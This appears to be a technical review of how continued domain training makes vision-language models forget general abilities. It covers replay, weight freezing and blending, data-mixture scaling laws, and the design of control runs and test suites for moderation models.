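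*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The researchers taught a language model facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and then trained it only on new people whose answers overlapped with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed early, before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the new training data contained no facts about group A, and later declined slowly and permanently.

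They explain this with a simplified network. It represents each question by a key, a list of numbers with one part common to all questions and one part of its own. If α is the strength of the common part, the internal representation h of an old fact changes during training at a rate of about

dh/dt = −α · (average error gradient on the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together. If the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, this movement favours that part, and the model stops giving old answers from elsewhere. But the differences between the old facts remain. Even at the lowest point, most of group A's correct answers still ranked first among the answers from their own part of the vocabulary.

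The recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift leaves less room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned those details for the new facts, the shift starts to hurt its performance on them, so further training reduces the shift and the old facts become accessible again. The slow decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and don't reverse.

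A moderation model has a very small set of answers, so by this account a sudden early drop in its general scores could come mostly from knowledge being hidden rather than lost. More varied answers don't fully prevent a decline. When the new answers overlapped with those of both groups, Palit and colleagues saw no collapse, but recall of both groups declined steadily. They studied invented facts in text, and the effect may be weaker or more complicated in a large VLM.

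### Tests that separate the causes

Four tests can help to separate knowledge that is lost from knowledge that is only hard to reach.

| Test | What it bypasses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient answer extraction | wrong layout, extra text | accepts vague or irrelevant answers |
| Worked examples in the prompt | a forgotten way of answering | the examples may teach the task |
| Scoring answer likelihoods | the need to write an answer | a bias towards some words also affects the options |
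| Brief retraining | format, drift and hidden facts | the model may learn the answers again |

Lenient extraction takes the least work, because it needs only the saved answers, and it would suit Xuanwu's format errors. A human should check some of the newly accepted answers, because the judge in *SEFE* had problems.

Adding worked examples to the prompt, as Harmon and colleagues did for base models, requires rerunning the evaluation but no training. Examples from a different subject can show the model how to answer without giving it useful facts.

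Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, without having the model write one. Suppose a moderation model answers a multiple-choice question with "unsafe", which it gives a probability of 0.90, and gives the options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. If A is correct, the model is wrong under ordinary scoring, which grades the written answer, but right under likelihood scoring. When options are several words long, each option's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, usually divided by the number of tokens so that long options aren't at a disadvantage.

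Scoring by likelihood would not have helped the model that Li and colleagues tested, because that model gave the object's name a higher likelihood than the correct option. It also suits knowledge tests better than mathematics, where a model may need to write out its working before the right answer becomes likely. If Arana and colleagues scored BertaQA by likelihood, as they did their multiple-choice image tests, then a wrong answer format can't explain the loss on that test.

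Brief retraining is the most powerful of the four tests. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 within 150 steps of training on a new one. Retraining on half of the old task's data restored accuracy to close to 100 per cent for checkpoints from those first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent for the checkpoint at the end of the new task. That last checkpoint had scored only about 20 per cent before retraining, so nearly all of its apparent loss was recoverable.

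The retraining examples must not contain the answers to the test questions. To check chemistry knowledge, for example, a developer could retrain on history questions in the same format. The original checkpoint needs the same retraining, since it may improve too. If the gap closes, the knowledge was still there. If it stays open after all four tests, lost knowledge is the most likely explanation, although a better prompt or longer retraining could still reveal the knowledge.

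## Which training choices reduce the loss?

The best-supported way to reduce forgetting is replay, which mixes general data into the domain training, but almost all the controlled evidence for replay in continued pretraining comes from text-only training. Methods that limit how far the weights move have worked well on vision-language models, but only in short fine-tuning on single tasks, with far less data than a moderation company would use for continued pretraining.

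### Replay and its price

The next-token loss counts only the current training data. If a share ρ of those data is general, the model in effect minimises

L = (1 − ρ) · L(domain) + ρ · L(general)

so an update that makes general text less likely now raises the loss. The share ρ is the replay fraction.

Replay requires either training on less domain data or using more computation. If a developer has enough computation to train on 10 billion tokens, a replay fraction of 0.2 leaves 8 billion for the domain. A fraction of 0.62, roughly Xuanwu VL-2B's share when counted in samples, leaves 3.8 billion. Keeping 10 billion domain tokens at a replay fraction of ρ requires training on 10/(1 − ρ) billion in total, which is 12.5 billion in the first case and 26.3 billion in the second.

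Replay can partly offset this drawback by improving performance on the target task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained text models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million distinct tokens from the target domain. With the best replay fraction, the models reached a target loss that would otherwise have required 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

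Kotha and Liang then tested replay on larger models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on recorded web-browsing sessions, scored 32.86 per cent without replay and up to 4.5 points more with it. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, replay added up to two points on a Basque common-sense test, but this gain could be chance because the test has only about 500 questions.

Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay improves performance on the target task. The sudden switch to new data makes the first training steps unstable, and a model overfits when it sees a small dataset many times. Both problems should be milder for a company with a large moderation corpus, so it should probably expect a smaller gain in the domain. Kotha and Liang measured only the target task, so their results don't show how much general ability replay preserved.

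Most companies don't have the data that trained the model they start from. Kotha and Liang used public datasets instead. The original model can also write the replay data before domain training starts. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that such samples were good enough to replace real pretraining data when a general text model was trained further on mathematics. Forgetting was lowest when the training also penalised changes in the model's output probabilities on the replayed text, though ordinary training on that text was only slightly worse. For a VLM, developers would also have to supply public images and pair them with the model's answers, which these experiments did not try.

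### Choosing replay during training

A fixed replay fraction spends the same effort on knowledge that is safe as on knowledge that is disappearing. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let general and domain passages compete for places in each training batch. The scores are

- general passage: current model's loss − original model's loss
- domain passage: current model's loss − loss of a specialist trained only on the domain

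A general passage's score is the amount its loss has risen above the original model's, which measures forgetting. A domain passage's score is the amount its loss exceeds the specialist model's, which measures how much is left to learn. The passage with the higher score gets the place in the training batch. For example, a general passage whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.3 scores 0.3, so it is chosen over a domain passage that scores 0.2 because its loss is 1.9 and the specialist's is 1.7. At the start, the current and original models are identical, so every general passage scores zero and training uses almost only domain data. By the end of training, replayed general data had risen to between 19 and 32 per cent of the batch.

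The first test used Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a text model whose original pretraining data were available. With Replay on Demand, the model learned legal text as well as it did with a fixed 10 per cent replay, but its general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its scores on general tasks fell by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7. On German text, the method replayed the most vulnerable kinds of data at up to 2.1 times their share of the replay pool.

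Qwen3.5's pretraining data are not public, so Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as a stand-in. The next table shows the German results for three models. For the two larger models, a smaller model selected the batches in advance.

| Model | Training | Loss on German text | Rise in general loss | Drop on general tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | no replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
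| Qwen3.5-9B | fixed 32% replay | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Nemotron-30B | no replay | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron-30B | fixed 32% replay | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron-30B | Replay on Demand, batches from 12B | 1.805 | 0.076 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | no replay | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | fixed 32% replay | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |
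| Qwen3.5-35B | Replay on Demand, batches from 4B | 1.751 | 0.024 | 5.0 |

Any replay was much better than none, and it hurt German performance very little. For Qwen3.5-35B, both kinds of replay even lowered the German loss, which fits Kotha and Liang's finding. The choice between the two kinds matters less. Fixed replay at 32 per cent had the smallest drop on general tasks for all three models, although each result comes from a single run and the differences for the larger models are small. The main advantage of Replay on Demand is that the developer doesn't have to search for a good replay fraction.

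Stand-in data seem to weaken the signal that Replay on Demand uses. A model can lower its loss on unfamiliar text by learning that text, which hides some of what it has forgotten elsewhere. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning and mathematics scores fell by about 10 points without replay. With Replay on Demand, they still fell by about 6 points, even though the model's general loss had hardly risen.

The method also needs more computation, because developers must first train the specialist, which can be a smaller model, and the current model must score twice as many passages as it trains on at each step. The general tasks were all multiple-choice, so they would not detect the loss of output formats and weaker instruction following that account for much of the damage in other studies.

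Qwen3.5 can process images, but Thede and colleagues trained it on text alone. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) tests replay on two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, but during reinforcement learning, which did not visibly lower Yuvion VL's average scores on general benchmarks. Neither Hello Group nor Alibaba has published a comparison of replay fractions in continued pretraining.

### Timing and order

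A developer who controls the original pretraining can add some of the domain data there instead of saving it all for the end. In Kotha and Liang's small models, trained with one continuous learning-rate schedule, replay alone raised data efficiency by a factor of 1.85 for mathematics and 2.06 for instruction following. Also moving some of the domain data into the original pretraining raised these factors to 2.49 and 4.80. For code, replay alone gave a factor of 1.53, and adding data early did not increase it.

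Mixing domain data into pretraining can also reduce forgetting. In one set of experiments, researchers pretrained a language model with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Throughout pretraining, they mixed in a specialised corpus of 300 million tokens, repeated many times but making up at most 5 per cent of the total. They then fine-tuned the model on the same corpus as usual. Its final loss on unseen domain text was 0.8 per cent lower for chemistry, 1.5 per cent lower for mathematical proofs and 2.0 per cent lower for symbolic music than that of a model trained on the corpus only in fine-tuning. In chemistry, where the researchers plotted both losses, using more domain data in pretraining also led to a lower loss on general text.

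Replay did not fully make up for late exposure to the domain data. In the music experiment, 10 per cent replay during fine-tuning helped the model that was trained on the corpus late, but its loss on music stayed well above that of the early-exposed model, which used no replay. This is probably because pretraining mixes the domain examples with general data, so the model can train on them dozens of times before it overfits. With only 3 million domain tokens, the examples were repeated too often and early exposure could do harm.

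This approach requires a new pretraining run, which rules it out for most companies that start from a finished open model. Hello Group started from a finished language model but did its own vision pretraining, so it could have added moderation examples there.

The order of the training data matters even when the total stays the same. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained text models with 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, arranged in different ways.

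| Arrangement of the same data | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics, then knowledge | 31.78 | 0.76 |
| Mixed throughout | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Mixed throughout, mathematics loss counted double | 32.27 | 38.59 |

When the models were trained on mathematics first and knowledge second, their GSM8K score fell by 17.74 points from its earlier peak. In the reverse order, their MMLU score fell by only 1.63 points, but it was never far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

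The last row counts the mathematics loss double, a choice that the replay fraction doesn't capture. This makes errors on mathematics affect the weights more strongly without showing the model more mathematics, whereas adding mathematics to the mix would do both. The gain of almost 11 points on GSM8K is much too large to be sampling error, but the gain on MMLU could be chance. A moderation developer could use the same idea in reverse, by giving a small amount of replay a larger weight. This would save tokens, but the experiment trained models from scratch and did not test it in continued pretraining.

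### Predicting a safe mixing ratio

Developers usually choose the share of domain data by trial and error. A scaling law for mixtures replaces some of the trials with a formula fitted to smaller or shorter training runs, which predicts the loss for other mixtures. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, used such a formula to estimate the largest safe share of domain data in continued pretraining. They trained four text models on 200 billion general tokens, then continued for 20 billion tokens with different shares of financial text. For a fixed amount of training, they modelled each loss as

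L(R) = α · R^s + β

where R is the domain share and the other three numbers come from fitting the curve, separately for the domain loss and the general loss. The domain loss falls as R rises. The general loss stays almost flat at first and then climbs.

Gu and colleagues count a share as safe if the general loss ends no more than 0.05 above its starting point and has stopped rising. A rise of 0.05 means the model gives the correct token in general data about 5 per cent less probability on average. The largest safe share was 29.8 per cent for the model with 460 million parameters, 34.9 per cent at 940 million, 41.4 per cent at 1.6 billion and 47.8 per cent at 3.1 billion.

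A ratio that suits one model size may therefore be wrong for another. The largest model's ratio would damage the smallest model, and the smallest model's ratio would leave some of the largest model's capacity for domain data unused. Gu and colleagues say their law can't predict the ratio for one size from experiments on another.

The safe share also depends on the domain and the length of training. For academic papers, which made up about a tenth of the original data, it was 36.7 per cent for the smallest model. Longer training allows a larger share, because the general loss tends to rise early and then recover. New data made up 38 per cent of Xuanwu's mid-training samples, counting instruction examples as well as moderation and spam data. That is below the 41.4 per cent limit for the model nearest its size, but the comparison is loose because Xuanwu's share counts samples rather than tokens,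 its data include images, and its language model had already been trained on 180 times as much text.

Other evidence suggests that size matters less when the aim is the lowest average loss. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, fitted laws for text, vision and multimodal models trained from scratch. Their simpler law is

L = E + 1 / Σ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ + A/N^α + B/D^β

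where hᵢ is the share of each kind of data, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The shares appear in a separate term from N and D, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. A second version lets A and B depend on the shares, which makes the best mixture change with scale. For multimodal models, it predicts that larger models should get more text.

The second version predicted the multimodal models' loss on text slightly better, with an average error of 0.37 per cent instead of 0.44. But the mixtures the two laws recommended worked about equally well in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Shukor and colleagues asked which mixture is best for a new model and did not study continued pretraining, so their results don't contradict those of Gu and colleagues, who asked how much domain data a trained model can tolerate.

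Fitting such a law requires trial runs. Shukor and colleagues needed about 10 mixtures for three or four kinds of data and about 20 for more. They also assumed an unlimited supply of fresh data, which few companies have in their own field. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a law for limited data that predicts the best share of domain data from the token budget and the size of the domain dataset. It also reports that a formula treating all tokens as interchangeable failed completely.

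All these laws predict loss on text, not benchmark scores. A model that has started answering multiple-choice questions with "unsafe" could still have a normal loss on encyclopedia articles, so a developer should also test a model trained at the chosen ratio on general benchmarks.

### Limiting how far the weights move

Another approach is to accept the domain data as they are and restrict what they can change. Near the original weights, the rise in general loss is roughly

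½ · Σ hᵢ · (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the general loss rises when weight i moves. The damage is small if all the weights move only a little, or if the ones that move have low curvature. The formula assumes that the original model was at a minimum of the general loss, which is only approximately true.

A lower learning rate is the simplest way to keep the weights close to their original values. It also slows learning, and the model can still form habits that hurt its performance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost ten points on new questions about familiar images after training at a low rate. Developers normally lower the learning rate almost to zero before they release a model, and fine-tuning then has to raise it again. Kotha and Liang found that adding target data before this final decline was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as fine-tuning afterwards,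 so they ask developers to also release the checkpoint from before the decline.

Freezing parts of the model prevents those parts from changing at all. Training only the attention projections, or freezing the down projection, preserved most of the general scores when VLMs learned five visual skills in a row. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction:

W′ = W + B · A

B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, but the change can still be harmful, as it was in the small VLM that learned to give racist answers.

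### Blending old and new weights

Developers can also train without constraining the weights, then move some of them back toward their original values. Simple weight averaging mostly failed to repair forgetting in published text models. Thede and colleagues found that when averaging preserved more of the domain learning, it led to considerably more forgetting than Replay on Demand.

Averaging treats every weight alike, even though some matter mainly to the new task and others mainly to the old ones. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, choose a separate blend for each weight. They minimise the estimated damage to both tasks, which gives

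λ = α·h(old) / (h(new) + α·h(old))

where h(old) and h(new) are the weight's curvatures for the general tasks and the new task, and α sets the importance of the general tasks. λ is how far the weight moves back towards its old value. With α = 0.1, a weight with curvature 30 for the old tasks and 1 for the new one moves three quarters of the way back. A second version makes an all-or-nothing choice for each weight, restoring a fixed share of them to their old values.

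The table gives rounded results for the second version. The general average covers eight image-based tests, and the arrows link the scores of the original model, the fine-tuned model and the blend, in that order.

| Model and new task | General average | New task |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions needing outside knowledge | 66 → 50 → 66 | 53 → 58 → 60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 66 → 54 → 61 | 12 → 54 → 52 |
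| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, captions | 76 → 68 → 73 | 31 → 52 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reading formulas | 71 → 61 → 71 | 21 → 73 → 75 |

The blends recovered most of the lost general performance and lost at most about two points on the new task. Part of the recovery was probably in how the models answered questions. In the first row, the score on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 70.4 to 24.5 after fine-tuning and returned to 70.6 in the blend.

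Estimating the curvature slowed fine-tuning by only about 8 per cent, but the method also needs a few examples of the old tasks. Yang and colleagues used eight per task, apparently from the same tasks that make up the general average, so the recovery may look better than it would on other abilities. They also trained only the last 12 layers of LLaVA's language model, or the last 6 of Qwen's, plus the connector, whereas continued pretraining usually changes every layer of the language model.

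### Choosing which weights to train

Training the early layers may be exactly where blending fails. In *Model-Dowser* (Hwang, Nguyen and Kim, 2026), several other blending methods worked while training changed only the last layers of a VLM, but their general scores collapsed when it reached the early ones. Model-Dowser chooses the weights before training instead. Its importance score for a weight is

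sensitivity of the output × size of the weight × strength of the incoming signal

The method trains only the weights with the lowest scores, by default the lowest tenth in each layer, and freezes the rest. It estimates the scores from 64 prompts that the model generates, so it needs none of the original data.

Hwang and colleagues trained the last 20 layers of two vision-language models on 10,000 examples from ImageNet-R, where the task is to name objects in drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered NVILA-Lite-2B's average score on six general tests from 62.3 to 21.7, while Model-Dowser lowered it only to 58.8. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average fell from 61.0 to 29.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 57.4 with Model-Dowser. On the new task, Model-Dowser scored at most two points lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

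Most of this protection comes from training only a small share of the weights, whichever ones they are. When Hwang and colleagues trained across all 28 layers of NVILA's language model, the average score for general capabilities was 13.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 54.5 after training a random tenth of the weights, and 56.6 after training the tenth that Model-Dowser chose. The choice mattered more when they trained half the weights, with an average of 39.2 for a random half and 47.5 for the half Model-Dowser chose.

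Training a random tenth of the weights is very easy to try, and a developer could combine it with replay. But Xuanwu's mid-training used 2.8 million samples, 280 times as many as these experiments used, and a tenth of the weights may not be enough to learn from that much data.

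## How should a stage-wise comparison be designed?

To find out how domain data affect a model, developers need a second training run that uses general data instead. They can't tell why a model changed from before-and-after scores alone.

### Checkpoints

All the checkpoints should come from one model's training, starting with the language model before vision training and adding one at the end of each stage. The original language model can be tested only on text, but its scores are worth including because Xuanwu's published results lack them. Developers should also say exactly which version they started from, which Xuanwu's and Yuvion VL's developers did not do.

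A stage-wise comparison needs at least one checkpoint per stage, but a single checkpoint's score is noisy. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) found that the ARC-Challenge scores of one-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points during the last 30 checkpoints of training. Averaging the scores of the last five or so checkpoints of each stage removes part of this noise, and requires only storage and some testing time.

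### The control run

The control run starts from the same checkpoint as the domain run. It has the same number of tokens, learning rates and frozen parts, but general data replace the domain data. The difference between the two finished runs is the effect of the domain data. The scores in this example are invented:

| Model | Domain tokens | General tokens | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | – | 62.0 |
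| Control run | none | 10 billion | 61.2 |
| Domain run | 4 billion | 6 billion | 60.0 |
| Domain-only run | 4 billion | none | 54.0 |

The model lost 2.0 points, but it would have lost 0.8 of them without any domain data, so the domain data account for 1.2. The control can also improve. If it had risen to 63.0 while the domain run stayed at 62.0, the domain data would have prevented a one-point gain without lowering the score. That missed gain matters only to a developer who would otherwise have done more general training.

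Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, used this kind of control for text models. They trained some models on a mix with 20 per cent code and kept others on the original web data, then fine-tuned both. For the one-billion-parameter model, final loss on general web text after fine-tuning on Python was almost the same with the code mix (3.070) as with the control (3.075). After fine-tuning on science questions, the loss was higher with the code mix (3.245) than with the control (3.201). The damage from one stage can therefore depend on the next, so the control should go through the same later stages as the domain run.

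A stricter control also keeps the order of the data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a repeat of all 23,852 updates in the official mid-training run of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The repeat used the same data in the same order, except for a few planned substitutions. A moderation developer could likewise replace each domain sample with a general one of similar length. General samples with images should replace domain samples with images, or the control would also get less vision training.

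The domain-only run measures the effect of replay. It uses the same 4 billion domain tokens without the general ones, and its learning-rate schedule is shortened to fit. In the example, the general data saved 6.0 points. Liu, Neubig and Xiong also found that mixed training did better than specialised data alone, on both the new task and general text. But their mixed code run began after 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining and their code-only run after 83 billion, so timing may explain part of the difference.

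Finally, the domain run and the control each need a second seed, to show how much the results vary between runs. In continued pretraining the starting weights are fixed, so a new seed mainly changes the order of the data. Comparing the last checkpoints of a single run is a partial substitute. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in initial weights or data order, and found that the benchmarks that varied most between runs were largely those that varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. Checkpoint comparisons can therefore identify unstable benchmarks with little extra compute, but they do not show how much a particular result would change if the run were repeated.

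These extra runs are feasible for a small model. Mid-training used about 9 per cent of the samples in Xuanwu's pipeline, or roughly 320 of its 3,500 GPU-hours if every sample took the same compute. A control, a second seed for both runs and one domain-only run would add a little over 1,000 GPU-hours, not counting any later stages.

### CapTrack, a model for the general suite

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026), from Thomson Reuters and several German research institutes, presents the most thorough published suite for measuring forgetting. It counts any harmful drift in a model's behaviour as forgetting, in addition to lost knowledge, and sorts abilities into three groups.

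| Group | Abilities | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do when prompted well | knowledge and skills, reasoning, use of context, faithfulness to evidence, robustness | MMLU-Pro, HumanEval, reworded GSM8K questions, mathematics in ten languages |
| WILL: what it does by default | willingness to answer, amount of information, style and length | harmful requests, open questions, first turns of conversations |
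| HOW: how reliably it carries out a request | following instructions, output format, tool use, several turns, long inputs, citations | IFEval, answers in a fixed JSON layout, follow-up questions |

CapTrack draws on 28 existing benchmarks and has 52 measures. The paper gives its size as about 19,300 samples in one place and 14,541 in another, probably because the larger figure includes reworded and reformatted versions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges 14 of the measures. To leave less to its judgment, the researchers ask it narrow questions, such as whether the source supports a single claim, and compute the score from the answers. When they repeated the analysis with other judges, the measured changes varied by a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points.

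The study tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after training on law or medicine. Supervised fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them from the domain. Preference training used 126,000 pairs of better and worse answers, 40 per cent of them from the domain. The preference training method keeps the model close to a frozen copy of the original. The table gives changes after supervised fine-tuning on law, as percentages of the original score.

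| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
| Share of the key points covered | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |

Some of the damage did not show up on the usual benchmarks. After training on law, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 per cent on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4 per cent. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones. With matched data and settings, preference training lowered the overall average by 2.7 per cent and supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 12.7 per cent. Preference training after fine-tuning also recovered some of the losses, reducing Llama's fall in instruction-following from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent.

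For the medium-sized models, Thede and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the legal mix with the same amount of general instruction data. The general data caused about as much forgetting overall, though some abilities were better and others worse. From a before-and-after comparison alone, readers would have blamed the legal data for losses that ordinary fine-tuning also causes. However, the contrast was weaker than it could have been because half of the legal mix was already general data.

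Removing the general half of the data also had mixed effects, which seems to conflict with the strong evidence for replay in continued pretraining. The training was short and gentle, and the general data came from public instruction sets, which may change a model's default style. LoRA and merging reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the gain in law.

CapTrack needs some changes before it can test a moderation model. It has no images, and it measures changes relative to the original score, so a fall from 20 to 18 per cent counts as a 10 per cent loss while a fall from 80 to 78 counts as 2.5. Reporting changes in percentage points avoids this. Some of its measures also track changes that a platform might welcome, such as shorter answers. The researchers ran every test three times but always took the most probable token, so the repeats are probably a poor measure of how much the answers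 vary.

### Choosing the tests

The general suite should cover at least six abilities: text reasoning, coding, knowledge, image understanding, instruction-following and calibration. Limits and averages should apply to abilities rather than single benchmarks, which are often noisy. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the successor to OLMo 2, describes how to group benchmarks using data. Its developers collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models and grouped the tests that ranked the models similarly, then moved a few so that each group had one answer format. They also dropped yes-or-no tests such as BoolQ, because models tended to swing between mostly "yes" and mostly "no" answers. A moderation model that has learned to give one-word verdicts may be especially prone to this.

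GPQA Diamond is too hard to register a loss in at least one small model besides Xuanwu. In *PRISM* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model scored between 19 and 23 per cent on it throughout mid-training, while its mathematics average rose by 14 points or more. Even MMLU can be too hard for a very small model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9 per cent on it after pretraining.

An alternative for small models is to measure the probability of the correct answer, in bits per byte:

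bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / number of bytes in the answer

If the correct answer is ten bytes long and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, the score is 1.0 bits per byte. Lower scores are better, and the measure changes gradually even when the model never gets a question right. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between different models by the variation between checkpoints of one model. For one-billion-parameter models, switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. The measure should supplement the ordinary scores, because it doesn't show whether the model can write a usable answer, and a new tendency to say "unsafe" would make it worse even if no knowledge were lost.

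A test that is too easy can detect serious damage, since even a score of 95 per cent can fall, but it does not cover the harder abilities that may decline first. GSM8K and MMLU are too easy in this sense for models the size of Yuvion VL 32B. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which has 26,500 questions from 285 graduate subjects, are better knowledge tests at that size. For mathematics and code, the Olmo 3 developers used DeepMind Math and LBPP. The base models they compared with their 7-billion-parameter model scored at most 48 per cent on DeepMind Math and 32 per cent on LBPP. LiveCodeBench is another option for code, and MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU with up to ten answer choices per question.

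Many familiar tests are simply too small. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions a paired comparison needs:

questions = (2.49 · √d / m)²

where d is the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and m is the largest acceptable loss. With that many questions, a model with no true loss has an 80 per cent chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. (Singh applies the formula to a two-sided test, where the chance is only about 60 per cent.) The next table turns the formula round to give the smallest limit each test can support if 15 per cent of answers change.

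| Test | Questions | Smallest workable limit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.7 |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| MMMU | 900 | 3.2 |
| IFEval | 541 | 4.1 |
| MBPP | 500 | 4.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.5 |

HumanEval alone therefore can't support a three-point limit. Pooling it with MBPP gives 664 problems and a workable limit of 3.7 points, and running several attempts at each problem would lower the limit further. For instruction-following, FollowBench adds 1,850 prompts to IFEval's 541, though a language model has to judge some of the answers.

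Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be right about 80 per cent of the time. It matters in moderation because platforms often send uncertain cases to human reviewers. To measure it, developers sort answers into bands by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) · |accuracy − average confidence|

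If half the answers fall in a confidence band that averages 95 per cent, but only 80 per cent of them are right, that band adds 7.5 points to the calibration error. The answers can come from both the knowledge questions and the moderation test, so measuring calibration needs no extra benchmark.

### The safety suite

A safety suite needs many harmless items, because when violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 270 of 10,000 posts break the rules, close to the rate that researchers found among random Bluesky posts. A model with 95 per cent recall catches about 257 of them. If it also flags 5 per cent of the harmless posts, it raises 487 false alarms, and only about a third of its flags are correct. If it flags 1 per cent of the harmless posts, nearly three quarters of its flags are correct.

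Developers should report the false-alarm rate beside recall for every category. They can check whether training has only made a model more likely to label posts "unsafe" by setting each checkpoint's cut-off so that it flags 1 per cent of harmless posts, then comparing recall. About 5,000 harmless posts are enough to measure a 1 per cent rate to within 0.3 percentage points. They should include both ordinary posts and posts, such as news photographs of weapons, that closely resemble violations.

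New policies need a separate test. One way is to leave a whole category of violation out of training and test on it. Another is to show the model each post twice, under two written policies that require opposite verdicts, and count the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A model that ignores the policy and repeats a learned verdict then scores zero. If the model will also talk to users, the suite should also test whether it refuses harmful requests. In CapTrack, preference training made the Llama models refuse 7.1 per cent fewer harmful requests than the original models did.

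### Running the tests

Every checkpoint should get the same questions, prompts, image resolution, answer-length limit, decoding settings and answer-extraction program. When Singh changed only the extraction program, a model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent on the same outputs.

Published comparisons sometimes change the test settings between stages. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a model's average score on one suite rises from 27.9 to 46.3 during mid-training, but the input limit also rises from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The higher limit probably explains little of the gain, since most questions of this kind are short, but keeping it fixed would have ruled it out as a cause. *ArchSpace* does keep the limits fixed on its long-input tests.

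If base checkpoints need worked examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned ones should get the same examples. A more thorough solution is to give a copy of each checkpoint the same short, general instruction tuning and test the copies. *MIRA* (2026), a study of how to select mid-training data, compares its models only after identical fine-tuning. This approach works well for the domain run and the control, but the tuning can repair some of the damage, so developers should also publish the pre-tuning scores.

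For most of its tests, *OPEN-1B* uses whichever of two question formats gives each model the better score. This is reasonable when ranking base models, but in a stage-wise comparison it could hide a loss, because the best format may change from one checkpoint to the next. A stage-wise comparison should report the scores for both formats at each checkpoint.

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, have got into the training data. Developers should search all the training data for matching text and near-identical images, and note any use of a benchmark's official training questions. *Yuvion VL* describes how Alibaba used text and image fingerprints to remove duplicates from its general reasoning data, and the same fingerprints could find overlaps with the tests. Even without contamination, developers may choose data and settings that happen to suit the test suite.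 The Olmo 3 developers protected against this by not running four of their benchmarks until the model was finished.

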